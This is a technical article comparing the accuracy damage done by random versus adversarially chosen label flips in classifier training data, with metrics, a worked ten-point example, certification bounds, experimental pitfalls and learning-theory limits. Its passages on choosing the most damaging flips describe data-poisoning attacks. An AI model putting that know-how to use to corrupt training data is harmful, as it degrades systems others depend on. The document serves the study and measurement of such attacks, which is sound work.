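# Random versus adversarially chosen label flips: measuring and explaining the difference in damage

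## What is compared and how the damage is counted

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. It learns from examples, each labeled with its category. A *label flip* replaces one example's label with a wrong one and leaves the rest of the example unchanged. Flips generally make the classifier less accurate, and how much less depends on which labels are flipped as well as how many.

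This section compares two ways of picking which labels to flip. *Random flips* come from a uniform draw, which gives every example the same chance regardless of its content or the classifier. *Chosen flips* come from a rule or a search that aims to lower accuracy as far as possible. Random flips roughly model careless labelling, while chosen flips model an attacker and also suggest how bad an unlucky pattern of honest mistakes could be. Anyone who has tested a classifier with random label errors needs to know the difference in damage to estimate what deliberate errors would do.

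Many people are in a position to flip labels. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, give the example of spam filters that learn from user feedback, where an attacker needs only an account protected by the same filter. They also mention online tools that ask users to confirm a verdict on a submitted file, and websites that recruit workers for spam campaigns. Detectors are trained on data from those websites, so the websites' administrators can pollute it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, consider annotators who choose labels from a fixed list for images that someone else has picked, and who can therefore tamper only with the labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes that in federated learning, which spreads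 training over many users' devices, each user controls all the labels on their own device.

### The basic terms

A *training set* is a collection of examples, each consisting of features and a label. The *features* are numbers that describe the item, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Training adjusts the numbers inside a *classifier* until its outputs agree with the labels in the training set as far as possible.

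A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs for which the total is zero. It is a point if there is one feature and a straight line if there are two.

A *support vector machine* (SVM) is a linear model trained to keep both its weights and its penalties on the training examples small. The penalty for an example x is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label, written as −1 or +1, and f(x) is the model's total for x. The quantity y·f(x) is the example's *margin*, which is positive on the correct side of the boundary and negative on the wrong side. Only examples with a margin below 1 are penalized.

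A *kernel* is a function k that measures how similar two examples are. With a kernel the SVM can draw a curved boundary, and its total becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b,

where the sum runs over the training examples and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Each training label yᵢ appears in the formula as a vote on the new example x. A flip reverses that vote, and because training then starts again from the altered labels, it can change the weights of all the other votes too.

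A *neural network* passes the features through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training changes all the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training set.

*Clean test accuracy* is the share of examples the classifier gets right on a separate test set whose labels nobody has tampered with.

### Damage, damage gap and matched-damage ratio

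Write A(S) for the clean test accuracy after training with the labels of a set S of examples flipped, and A(∅) for the accuracy after training on the clean labels. The *damage* of S is

D(S) = A(∅) − A(S).

The *flip budget* k is the number of labels that may change, or that number as a fraction of the training set. At a budget of k, random flips do a damage of

D_random(k) = the average of D(S) over all sets S of k examples,

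which in practice means the average over some number of random draws. Chosen flips do a damage of D_chosen(k) = D(S*), where S* is the one set that the search came up with. The *damage gap* is the difference in percentage points:

gap(k) = D_chosen(k) − D_random(k).

The *matched-damage ratio* expresses the same comparison in flips. Find the number m of random flips that does as much damage as the k chosen ones, so that D_random(m) = D_chosen(k). Then

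ratio(k) = m / k.

With more than two classes a flip also needs a new label, and S has to record which wrong class each example receives.

The gap and the ratio can give quite different impressions of the same experiment, so both are worth computing. If random flips barely hurt a classifier, even a gap of two points can go with a very large ratio, because it takes a great many random flips to lose two points.

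Many papers report test error instead of accuracy, and the damage is then the error after flipping minus the error before. For example, Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of the 200 training labels in an artificial data set with two features. The error of a kernel SVM rose from 2.5% to 21.75%, so the damage was 19.25 percentage points.

Damage is the accuracy lost over the whole test set. Measured this way, adversarially chosen flips are a form of what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls availability poisoning, an attack during training that degrades a model indiscriminately. NIST distinguishes this from targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction on a few selected inputs, and from backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when an input contains a certain pattern. A targeted or backdoor attack can succeed completely and still cause almost no damage by this measure.

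### A worked example with ten points

A small example has ten training points, each with one feature x and a label y. The inputs −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 have the label −1, and the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have the label +1. Least squares fits a line ax + b to the labels by choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of (y − ax − b)², and the classifier predicts the sign of ax + b. To keep the arithmetic short, the test set is the same ten points with their correct labels.

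The inputs add up to 0 and their squares add up to 110, so the solution is simple:

a = Σxy / 110 and b = Σy / 10,

and the decision boundary lies at −b/a. With clean labels Σxy is 30 and Σy is 0. The boundary is at 0 and all ten predictions are right.

Flipping the label of +5 lowers Σxy to 20 and Σy to −2, which gives a = 0.18 and b = −0.2. The boundary moves to 1.1, which puts the point +1 on the negative side, so the classifier gets one point in ten wrong. Flipping the label of +1 instead lowers b by the same amount but lowers Σxy only to 28. The line is steeper than after the first flip, so the boundary moves only to 0.79 and no prediction changes.

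Flipping the point +j puts the boundary at 11/(15 − j). For +2 and +3, the boundary is at 0.85 and 0.92, which causes no errors. For +4, it falls exactly on the point +1, and we count this tie as half an error. By symmetry, the negative points give the same results. A random single flip therefore causes (0 + 0 + 0 + ½ + 1)/5 = 0.3 errors on average, a damage of 3%, compared with 10% for the most damaging flip.

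Two flips can reinforce each other or cancel. Flipping +5 and +4 moves the boundary to 3.67 and causes three errors. Flipping +5 and −5 makes the line flatter, but b is still zero, so the boundary stays at 0 and no prediction changes. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 take one point from each side, and none of these does any damage. The ten pairs on the positive side cause 20.5 errors in total, and the ten on the negative side cause another 20.5. The average over all pairs is 41/45 = 0.91 errors, or about 9.1% damage, while the most damaging pair does 30%.

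The example is small enough to go through every set of three and four flips as well.

| Labels flipped | Possible sets | Average damage, random flips | Greatest possible damage | Damage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.0% | 10% | 7.0 points |
| 2 | 45 | 9.1% | 30% | 20.9 points |
| 3 | 120 | 21.4% | 50% | 28.6 points |
| 4 | 210 | 29.9% | 100% | 70.1 points |

The same table gives the matched-damage ratio. One well-chosen flip does 10% damage, slightly more than two random flips. Interpolating between two and three random flips gives a ratio of about 2.1. Two well-chosen flips do 30% damage, almost exactly as much as four random flips, so the ratio is 2.0. The ratio therefore barely changes between the first two rows, although the gap triples.

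The four flips in the last row are +5, +4, −5 and −4. Together they bring Σxy down to −6 while b stays at zero, so the line slopes the wrong way and all ten predictions are wrong. Flipping only +5 and −5 does no damage. The damage from a set of flips is not the sum of the damage its members do separately, which makes the worst set hard to find.

Using ten points and a least-squares line exaggerates some effects. Squared error gives points far from the boundary a strong influence on the line, and the flips would rank differently with another classifier.

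### Why a measured gap is a lower bound

The table could list the greatest possible damage because there were at most 210 sets to try. With 100 training examples and 10 flips, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets, and a computer that trained and tested a thousand classifiers every second would need roughly 550 years to try them all. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, call exhaustive enumeration infeasible beyond one or two flips. Xiao and colleagues class the problem for SVMs as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of it in a reasonable time.

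Experimenters therefore search a tiny fraction of the possible sets of flips and report the most damaging one they find. Another set may do more damage, so the search can underestimate the worst case but can't overestimate it. The average damage from random flips can be estimated by drawing more sets, so the measured gap between random and adversarial damage is a lower bound on the true gap.

The ten points show how loose this bound can be. Suppose a search adds one flip at a time, always choosing one that does the most damage at that step. It can flip +5, then +4, then +3, and its damage matches the best possible in every row of the table up to that point. Whichever point it flips fourth, the damage stays at 50%, so the measured gap at four flips would be 20.1 points, when the true gap is 70.1.

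Even an attacker who knows everything about the victim faces this problem. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) grants the attacker perfect knowledge of the training data, the features and the learning algorithm, which it admits is unrealistic, and the attack still has to build its set one flip at a time. A search can also miss the most damaging set because of what it maximises. Xiao and colleagues' search uses a smooth penalty over the training examples, because the attacker cannot observe the true error rate, and the set that is worst by that penalty may not be the one that reduces accuracy the most. They ran four searches against the same SVMs, and the slowest stood out for the damage it found. If they had published only a faster one, some of their gaps would have been smaller, even with the same classifiers and data.

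An average over only a few random draws can underestimate the damage from random flips, which inflates the gap. The bound also applies only to the test examples used to count the damage. If the search used those same examples to pick its flips, some of the damage may be specific to them and not recur on new data.

A few methods bound the worst case from above with a *certificate*, a proved limit on what any set of flips within a budget can do to a prediction. Sabanayagam and colleagues go furthest and compute the exact worst case for kernel SVMs and for extremely wide neural networks, whose training follows the same equations as a kernel SVM's. They replace training on the flipped labels with the algebraic conditions that a trained SVM must satisfy, rewrite these as linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, and use a solver to find the set of flips that changes the most test predictions.

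They applied this to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one two-class citation data set with twenty labelled papers, the worst single flip changed on average 13.6% of the predictions of a standard graph network. The worst pair changed 44.4% and the worst three 53.2%. A few of these predictions may have changed from wrong to right, so the figures only approximate the damage. Exactness limits the size of the problem, so the experiments used 10 or 20 labelled examples per class.

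Larger training sets can be handled if each prediction is considered separately. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) regularises a kernel SVM so strongly that every training example gets the same weight α whatever the labels are. The prediction on a test input is then a sum of votes, and an attacker can overturn it with the fewest flips by flipping the labels with the largest supporting votes until the sum changes sign. The method works on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. For some of the test images, it proves that the prediction stays correct whichever 1,000 training labels an attacker flips.

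Such results cap the damage at A(∅) − c, where c is the share of the test set that is provably correct under any k flips. This cap can be far too high because it allows a different set of flips for each test example, while a real attacker must use one set for all of them. In the ten-point example, a single flip can overturn the prediction at +1 (by flipping +5) or the one at −1 (by flipping −5), but not both. Checking each prediction separately therefore gives a cap of 20%, twice the true worst case. For two flips, the cap is 60% and the true worst case is 30%. Sabanayagam and colleagues found the same effect on their citation data. When a fifth of the labels could be flipped, checking each prediction separately guaranteed none of the predictions for any of their graph networks, yet more than 40% of predictions were unchanged under the worst single set of flips.

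The true worst case for a classifier lies between the damage that a search finds and the limit that a certificate guarantees. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports both for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s by, in effect, taking a vote over many randomly relabelled copies of the training set. The accuracy after the attack and the certified accuracy were less than ten points apart, which leaves little room for the attack to have missed a much worse set of flips.

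## Setting equal budgets and a fair random baseline

The damage gap is the difference in damage between chosen and random flips at the same flip budget. Two experiments can both have a stated budget of 10% and still change different numbers of labels, or give the attacker a freedom that the random draw lacks. Any such mismatch affects the measured gap and looks like the effect of choosing flips well. Eight set-up choices matter here, and a careful reading of the methods section usually shows how the experimenters made them.

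### Flipping in place or adding mislabeled copies

With a training set of 1,000 examples and a budget of 10%, an attacker who flips labels in place leaves 900 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. An attacker who instead adds 100 mislabeled copies keeps all 1,000 correct labels, so the share of wrong labels is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In general, adding mislabeled examples with a budget of ε makes the share of wrong labels ε/(1 + ε). Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, count their budgets this way and note that even a budget of 100% fills only half the training set with poisoned data.

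Flipping a label and adding a mislabeled copy differ more in how strongly each change affects the classifier than in the share of training labels they make wrong. In a kernel SVM, flipping a label changes a vote from +1 to −1, which shifts the total by two. Adding a mislabeled copy shifts it by only one, because the new −1 vote leaves the original +1 in place. If all votes have the same weight, it takes two added copies to match one flip.

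If a paper adds flipped copies for both chosen and random flips, its gap will usually be smaller than an in-place gap at the same stated budget. Comparing one paper's in-place chosen flips with another's added random flips overstates the gap. A union of a clean set and a poisoned set in the notation, or the word "inject", indicates that a paper adds copies. A cap on the number of labels that differ from the originals, as in the work of Xiao and colleagues, indicates that it flips labels in place. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) uses a hybrid method that replaces clean examples with poisoned ones, which keeps the training set the same size. But its attack also alters the features, so its results can't be used to measure the damage from label flips alone.

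### Random labels that turn out to be correct

Many experiments on label noise pick a share of the examples and give each a label drawn uniformly from all the classes, including the true one. In *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019) say they replace a percentage of the labels "by random labels through uniform sampling". Taken literally, 40% noise over ten classes changes only about 36% of the labels, because about a tenth of the redrawn labels match the true ones.

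*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the conversion. If each label has a probability p of being redrawn from K classes, the real flip rate is

η = (K − 1)p / K.

With two classes, half of the redrawn labels are correct and 40% noise flips only 20%. The table compares this convention with added copies.

| Stated rate | Wrong labels, added copies | Wrong labels, redrawn from 2 classes | From 10 classes | From 100 classes |
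|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 10% | 18% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 28.6% | 20% | 36% | 39.6% |
| 80% | 44.4% | 40% | 72% | 79.2% |

Redrawing labels from all K classes leaves some of them unchanged, so the random baseline gets too few flips and the measured gap is too large. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls this convention symm-inc and uses symm-exc for draws that exclude the true label. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (2020) finds both in earlier work, so the phrase "symmetric noise" does not show which one a paper used. The probability of keeping the true label distinguishes them. At noise rate η, it is 1 − η if the draw excludes the true label and 1 − η + η/K if it includes it, as in *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022).

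A smaller mismatch arises when the experimenter flips each label independently with probability η instead of flipping a fixed number. With 500 examples and η = 0.1, the number of flips averages 50 with a standard deviation of 6.7. This variation adds scatter to the random baseline, and flipping exactly k randomly chosen labels avoids it.

### Uniform replacement and fixed class maps

With more than two classes, a fair random baseline chooses both the example and its wrong class at random. Some papers instead use a fixed map from each class to another. Lu and colleagues flip labels on MNIST, a standard set of images of the digits 0 to 9, by the rule y → 10 − y. As written, this rule leaves 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which is not a valid class. If the flips are spread evenly over the digits, a 3% budget gives only 2.4% of the labels a wrong but valid class. *From Inexact Gradients to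 Byzantine Robustness* (2026) uses (y − 1) mod 10, which changes every label to a different digit.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with one of the paper's results. At a budget of 100%, with a relabeled copy of every image, pictures of 1s and pictures of 9s would each carry the labels 1 and 9 equally often, so a classifier couldn't learn from the labels which digit is which. The same is true of 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6. Yet Lu and colleagues report an accuracy drop of only about 0.1 points, so the flips in that run probably did not follow the rule as written.

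The attack in their tables involves no search, and it isn't a uniform random baseline either. The tables list it only as "label flip" and credit it to *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), so a reader could mistake it for an optimized attack.

Flipping labels only between similar classes can create a larger gap between the stated flipping probability and the fraction of labels changed. For CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues relabel trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swap cats and dogs. This affects only five of the ten classes, so a flipping probability of 40% changes 20% of the training labels. For CIFAR-100, they flip labels from every class to the next one, so the same probability changes 40% of the labels.

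A class map can widen or narrow the gap. If it leaves some labels unchanged, the baseline is weaker and the gap grows. But a map also concentrates the errors, which tends to make each changed label more harmful and shrink the gap. When uniform flips change 40% of the labels in ten balanced classes, 60% of each class keeps the right label and each wrong label gets about 4.4%. A map gives the entire 40% to one wrong label, so its frequency is much closer to that of the right one. Readers can check a map by applying it to every class and counting how many labels change.

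When labels are flipped in only one direction, the stated rate may refer to a single class. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) relabels 5%, 10% or 15% of the attack samples as benign. If half of its 2,000 samples were attacks, the highest rate would change 150 labels. A random baseline at 15% of the whole pool would change 300, making the measured gap in damage too small. Flipping in one direction also limits the damage. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) relabels trucks as cars, and trucks make up about 3% of its examples. A classifier that got every truck wrong would lose only about three points of accuracy if its other predictions stayed the same.

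### The average draw or the worst one

In their experiments on artificial data, Xiao and colleagues ran each random attack ten times and kept the most damaging result instead of the average. This amounts to a crude search for harmful flips, so it understates the gap between random and adversarial flips.

In the ten-point example from the previous section, a random single flip does 10% damage with probability 0.2, 5% with probability 0.2 and none otherwise, for an average of 3%. The worst of ten independent draws averages 9.4%. The most damaging single flip does 10%, so comparing it with the worst draw instead of the average reduces the gap from 7 percentage points to 0.6. The distortion is smaller when damage varies less between random draws. If the damage is roughly normally distributed, the worst of ten draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

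Readers can recognize this choice by phrases such as "best over 10 repetitions". The most damaging draw is still worth reporting separately, since it shows what an attacker could gain by trying random sets and keeping the most damaging one. Error bars also need checking. For their real data sets, Xiao and colleagues plot half a standard deviation on each side of the average, so reading each side as a full standard deviation would halve the spread.

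### Flipping once or anew in every epoch

Most attacks fix the flips before training. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let the attacker look at the current model and choose flips again in every round, with a limit on the flips per round. Their random baseline flips the same number of labels under the same limits.

Two attacks with the same budget per epoch can still mislabel very different numbers of examples over a training run. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, a budget of 5% per epoch and 200 epochs of training. If the flips are fixed in advance, the same 50 examples have the wrong label in all 200 epochs. If random flips are redrawn each epoch, they reach about 400 different examples after ten epochs and practically all of them by the end, but each example has the wrong label in only about ten epochs. An adversarial search that chooses again each epoch may keep returning to the same 50 examples,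 or it may spread its flips over more of them.

Redrawing random flips during training gives the network less chance to memorize each wrong label, so redrawn flips will probably do less harm than fixed ones. An attacker who chooses new flips during training gains from reacting to the model. Both effects widen the gap between random and adversarial damage compared with an experiment that flips labels once. A flipping step inside the training loop indicates that an experiment uses this setup.

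The attacker's access matters as well as the budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi distinguish the share of examples the attacker controls from the share of those that the attacker may flip. Controlling 50 of 1,000 examples and flipping all of them uses a budget of 5%, and so does controlling 500 and flipping a tenth of them. In the first case the attacker can't choose which examples to flip, and with two classes there is only one other label, so the flips are the same as random ones. Narrow access therefore shrinks the gap in damage between adversarial and random flips, and two studies with the same overall budget are comparable only if the access is similar.

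### Tuning on clean or on flipped data

A *hyperparameter* is a setting that training does not adjust, such as the strength of regularization, which penalizes large weights. Xiao and colleagues chose their hyperparameters by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. They list a single set of values for each data set and kernel, so the settings did not change as more labels were flipped.

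A real defender might retune the hyperparameters when the training data is poisoned. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023) tuned the regularization on a small validation set with trustworthy labels, and found that it grew stronger as the number of poisoned points rose. They conclude that constant hyperparameters give an "overly pessimistic view" of robustness. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) makes the same point. Fixed settings therefore tend to overstate the damage that chosen flips would do to a defender who has clean data for tuning, and probably also the gap between chosen and random flips. It is uncertain how far this holds for pure label flips, because the poisoned points in the 2023 experiments had altered features.

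Without clean validation data, tuning can widen the gap between the damage from adversarial and random flips. The intrusion-detection study flips labels before it splits off the validation set, so the defender selects a model using corrupted labels. Suppose an attacker flips ten of 100 validation labels. Model A classifies all 100 examples correctly, while model B gets exactly those ten wrong because it has learned the attacker's boundary. On the flipped labels, A scores 90% and B scores 100%, so the defender picks B. Ten random flips would rarely match one model's mistakes this closely.

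A methods section should state whether the validation split was made before or after the labels were flipped, and whether tuning was repeated at each budget. It should give the same details for early stopping, since the number of epochs is also a hyperparameter. Choosing the epoch with the highest test accuracy is tuning on clean data.

### Whether the search uses the test set

A search that scores candidate sets of flips on the test set can pick sets that only look damaging on that test set. Suppose a search tries 1,000 sets, each of which truly does 5 points of damage, and the measured damage scatters around 5 with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the measurement errors are independent, the largest of the 1,000 results will average about 11.5 points. Random flips will average 5, so the experiment will show a gap of 6.5 points even though the true gap is zero.

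The remedy is to score candidates on separate data. Xiao and colleagues use the training examples with their original labels, and Lu and colleagues hold out 30% of the clean training data. The formula that a search maximizes is the better guide to which data the search used, because it includes the data set on which the attacker computes the loss. A term such as "perfect knowledge" is less helpful because Lu and colleagues apply it to attackers who have the test data, while Xiao and colleagues apply it to an attacker who knows the system and its training data.

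### Subsamples and full training sets

A budget of 3% is 30 labels out of 1,000, or 1,800 out of the 60,000 in MNIST. A search that adds one flip at a time therefore needs 60 times as many steps on MNIST as on 1,000 examples. If training time grows in proportion to the data, each step also takes 60 times as long, so the whole search takes 3,600 times as long. For this reason, experimenters often subsample. Xiao and colleagues, for example, drew 500 examples from each of their real data sets.

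The same percentage budget may not do the same damage on a subsample as on the full training set. Lu and colleagues held the budget at 3% and found that two earlier attacks became less effective as the training set grew. A gap measured on a subsample is therefore likely to overstate the gap on the full set, though the evidence is indirect because both attacks alter features. The attacks may have weakened because a larger training set makes the classifier more robust, or because the search does worse when it has more points to place. Readers can spot a subsample by comparing the stated number of training examples with the full size of the data set.

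### A minimal protocol

Lu and colleagues propose fixing the attacker's knowledge, the attack formulation and the data set size, and retraining the model from scratch with the same settings as the clean run. A comparison with random flips needs further rules. The numbers below are reasonable minimums, not established standards.

- Split the data into a training set, a set for scoring candidate flips, a set for tuning and a test set. Use the full training set if the search can handle it. Otherwise, run the comparison at two or more sizes.
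- Flip exactly k labels in place, once, before training. Test budgets of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.
- For the random baseline, draw k examples without replacement and give each a wrong class drawn uniformly from the other K − 1. If the attacker may flip only some examples or classes, restrict the random draw in the same way.
- Continue the random curve beyond 20% until it reaches the damage of the largest chosen set, since the matched-damage ratio depends on that point. If it never does, report the ratio as a lower bound.
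- Use at least 20 random draws per budget. If the damage has a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for its average is ±2.5 points with three draws, ±1.0 with six and ±0.5 with 20.
- Repeat everything on at least five splits of the data, with the same splits, training seeds and tuning procedure for chosen and random flips. Compute the gap on each split and give a 95% interval across splits.
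- Report the clean accuracy, the mean and standard deviation of the random damage, the worst random draw, the chosen damage, the gap and the matched-damage ratio. Add the size of the training set, a count of flips from each class to each other class, the hyperparameters at each budget, the data available to the search and the number of models it trained. If the flips change during training, also give the number of distinct examples they touched.
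- Run the search once more with random numbers in place of its scores. The gap should then be zero within its interval, and if it isn't, the two budgets are probably unequal.

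## What uniform random flips do to accuracy

Uniform random flips can do almost no damage to accuracy. With unlimited data and a learner that makes as few training errors as possible, they leave the best classifier unchanged, even when 40% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong. Random flips reduce accuracy in practice because real learners have limited data and may not minimize training errors.

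### Why symmetric noise leaves the best classifier unchanged

The *clean risk* R of a classifier is the probability that its prediction for a new example differs from the true label. The *noisy risk* R_η is the probability that the prediction differs from a label that noise flips with probability η. With two classes, a disagreement with the noisy label can arise in two ways. Either the prediction is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − R)η, or the prediction is wrong and the label right, with probability R(1 − η). The sum is

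R_η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

At 20% noise, a classifier with a clean risk of 5% has a noisy risk of 23%, and one with a clean risk of 10% has a noisy risk of 26%. The better classifier still has the lower risk, but its lead shrinks from five percentage points to three. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) uses the identity behind these figures to prove that uniform noise below 50% does not change which classifier makes the fewest errors. Angluin and Laird had already derived the same expression in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) for the rate at which a rule disagrees with noisy labels.

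With K classes, a wrong prediction can also happen to match a wrong label. If every wrong class is equally likely, this has probability η/(K − 1), and the noisy risk becomes

R_η = η + (1 − Kη/(K − 1))R.

The factor in front of R is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. At 80% noise in ten classes, the right label still appears 20% of the time, compared with 8.9% for each wrong one.

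*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves a matching result for classifiers that estimate the probability of each class and pick the largest. Below the threshold, symmetric noise moves the class probabilities closer together but keeps their order. A classifier whose estimates converge to the noisy probabilities as the data grows therefore reaches the lowest possible error, without knowing the noise rate. The proof covers some neural networks, but the result holds only in the limit of infinite training data.

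### What the identity assumes

The noise has to be uniform. If the flip probability η(x) depends on the example, an error on x counts towards the noisy risk with a weight of 1 − 2η(x), so errors in noisier regions count less. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* shows that a classifier with no clean errors still has the lowest noisy risk, but that otherwise another classifier may have a lower noisy risk than the best one. Chosen flips are an extreme case, with η(x) equal to 1 on the flipped examples and 0 on the rest. The weight on a flipped example is then −1, so getting its true label wrong lowers the learner's noisy risk.

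Even a difference between two classes matters. Priebe and colleagues quote a 1992 result by Lugosi for classes that flip at rates α and β. When the learner does not know the rates, its error can rise to

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β))

times the lowest possible error. If both classes flip at 20%, the factor is 1. If one flips at 10% and the other at 30%, it is 2, although the average noise rate in balanced classes is the same.

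The identity also counts errors, which is known as the *0-1 loss*. Most learners minimize a smoother penalty ℓ(z) on the margin z, because the number of errors changes in jumps and is hard to minimize. A flip reverses the sign of the margin, so random flips turn the expected penalty for an example into

(1 − η)ℓ(z) + ηℓ(−z) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(z) + η(ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)).

If ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z, the last term is constant and the best classifier again stays the best. The sum is constant for the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), but not for the hinge loss used by SVMs, where it is 2 for margins between −1 and 1 but 1 + |z| outside that range. With the hinge loss, random flips add a penalty for confident predictions, including correct ones, and can therefore change which classifier the learner selects.

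Ghosh and Manwani (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, cite counterexamples showing that the hinge loss, the log loss of logistic regression and the exponential loss can all fail under uniform noise. They prove that the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which is a hinge loss capped at a maximum value, tolerate it. The failures do not always occur, and how much they reduce accuracy depends on the data.

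### What is left in a finite sample

With limited data, random flips do not cancel exactly. Suppose a training set has equally many positive and negative examples, and b of them receive random flips. About half the flips turn positive labels negative, and the rest turn negative labels positive. The difference between the two counts averages zero and has a standard deviation of about √b, or about 22 for 500 flips. An attacker who makes all 500 flips in one direction creates a difference of 500.

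Random flips also shrink the signal. The least-squares line in the ten-point example depends on the labels only through Σxy and Σy. Random flips multiply the expected value of each sum by 1 − 2η and add scatter of order √b. The shrinkage alone does not move the decision boundary, because it scales the slope and the constant by the same factor. But it flattens the line, which makes the boundary more sensitive to the scatter.

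Copying each of the ten points 100 times shows the effect of sample size. With 200 random flips among the 1,000 examples, the slope falls to 60% of its clean value, and the boundary typically moves by about 0.15. The nearest points are at −1 and +1, so random flips do practically no damage, whereas two random flips among ten points, the same 20% budget, did 9.1% damage on average. The chosen flips, which now cover every copy of +5 and +4, still move the boundary to 3.67 and do 30% damage, so the damage gap grows from 20.9 points to at least 30.

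Random flips start to reduce accuracy on the larger data set only when they have removed most of the signal. In a typical draw, the boundary moves as far as the nearest points at a flip rate of about 44%. With two balanced classes, flipping half the labels at random leaves nothing to learn, so random flips of at most about half the labels can match the damage from chosen flips, as long as the chosen flips leave the classifier better than chance. The matched-damage ratio therefore cannot exceed about 50 at a budget of 1%, or 2.5 at a budget of 20%. A falling ratio at larger budgets may reflect only this ceiling. With K balanced classes, the ceiling is (K − 1)/K divided by the budget.

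### Limits from learning theory

Learning theorists ask what error a learner can guarantee, with high probability, for any distribution of examples. Angluin and Laird answered this for *random classification noise*, in which each label flips independently with probability η. They considered a list of N rules, one of which is correct. A rule with a true error above ε disagrees with the noisy labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). To make it unlikely that any such rule looks best by chance, it is enough to have

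m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples, where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 rules, a target error of 10% and a 5% probability of failure, this gives about 5,900 examples at 20% noise and 53,000 at 40%. For clean labels, a simpler calculation gives about 100. These sizes are sufficient and may be larger than necessary. Random noise below 50% therefore costs data, but puts no floor under the error.

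Unlike random flips, chosen flips can force a minimum error. In *nasty classification noise*, an adversary sees the whole sample and flips the labels of any share η of it. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced this model and the more general nasty noise in 2002. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) retells their argument for an error of 2η. Suppose two rules disagree on only one input, which makes up 20% of the data. If η is 10%, the adversary can flip exactly half of that input's labels. The data then looks the same whichever rule is true, so any fixed answer for that input is wrong under one of the rules, giving an overall error of 20%. Random flips at the same rate leave about 90% of the input's labels correct, so a majority vote recovers the answer.

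A learner that minimizes training errors can't have an error rate much above 2η if one of the rules it can choose is perfect. After the flips, the perfect rule disagrees with a share η of the training labels, so the rule the learner picks disagrees with at most that share. The two rules can then differ on at most 2η of the training examples. With unlimited data, random flips do this learner no damage, so its damage gap is at most twice the budget. Other learners can do worse. In the ten-point example, flipping 40% of the labels made least squares get every prediction wrong.

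Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who may replace examples entirely, features included, but cannot choose which ones. Each example becomes available for replacement with probability η. They prove that a learner can guarantee an error of ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε), which means ε must exceed η/(1 − η). Their proof constructs two rules that a learner cannot distinguish using the corrupted data. In a simple version, the rules disagree on only one input, which makes up a share ε of the clean data. After corruption, that input appears with its true label at a rate of (1 − η)ε. The adversary adds the same input with the opposite label at a rate of η, and the two rates are equal when ε = η/(1 − η).

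Random label flips impose no lower bound above zero on a classifier's error, as Angluin and Laird showed. In their introduction, Xiao and colleagues wrongly give a lower bound of η/(1 − η) for "stochastic" label noise, alongside 2η for adversarial noise. At a 10% budget, those bounds are 11.1% and 20%, a difference of 8.9 points, but the correct difference is 20 points. Kearns and Li do prove the η/(1 − η) bound for random classification noise when the learner sees examples of only one class, but an ordinary classifier sees both.

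| Noise model | What changes | Lowest error a fixed classifier can guarantee | At η = 10% | At η = 10%, if it may answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Each label, with probability η | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious errors | Features and labels of a random share η | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty classification noise | Labels of a share η that the adversary picks | 2η | 20% | 10% |
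| Nasty noise | Features and labels of a share η that the adversary picks | 2η | 20% | 15% |

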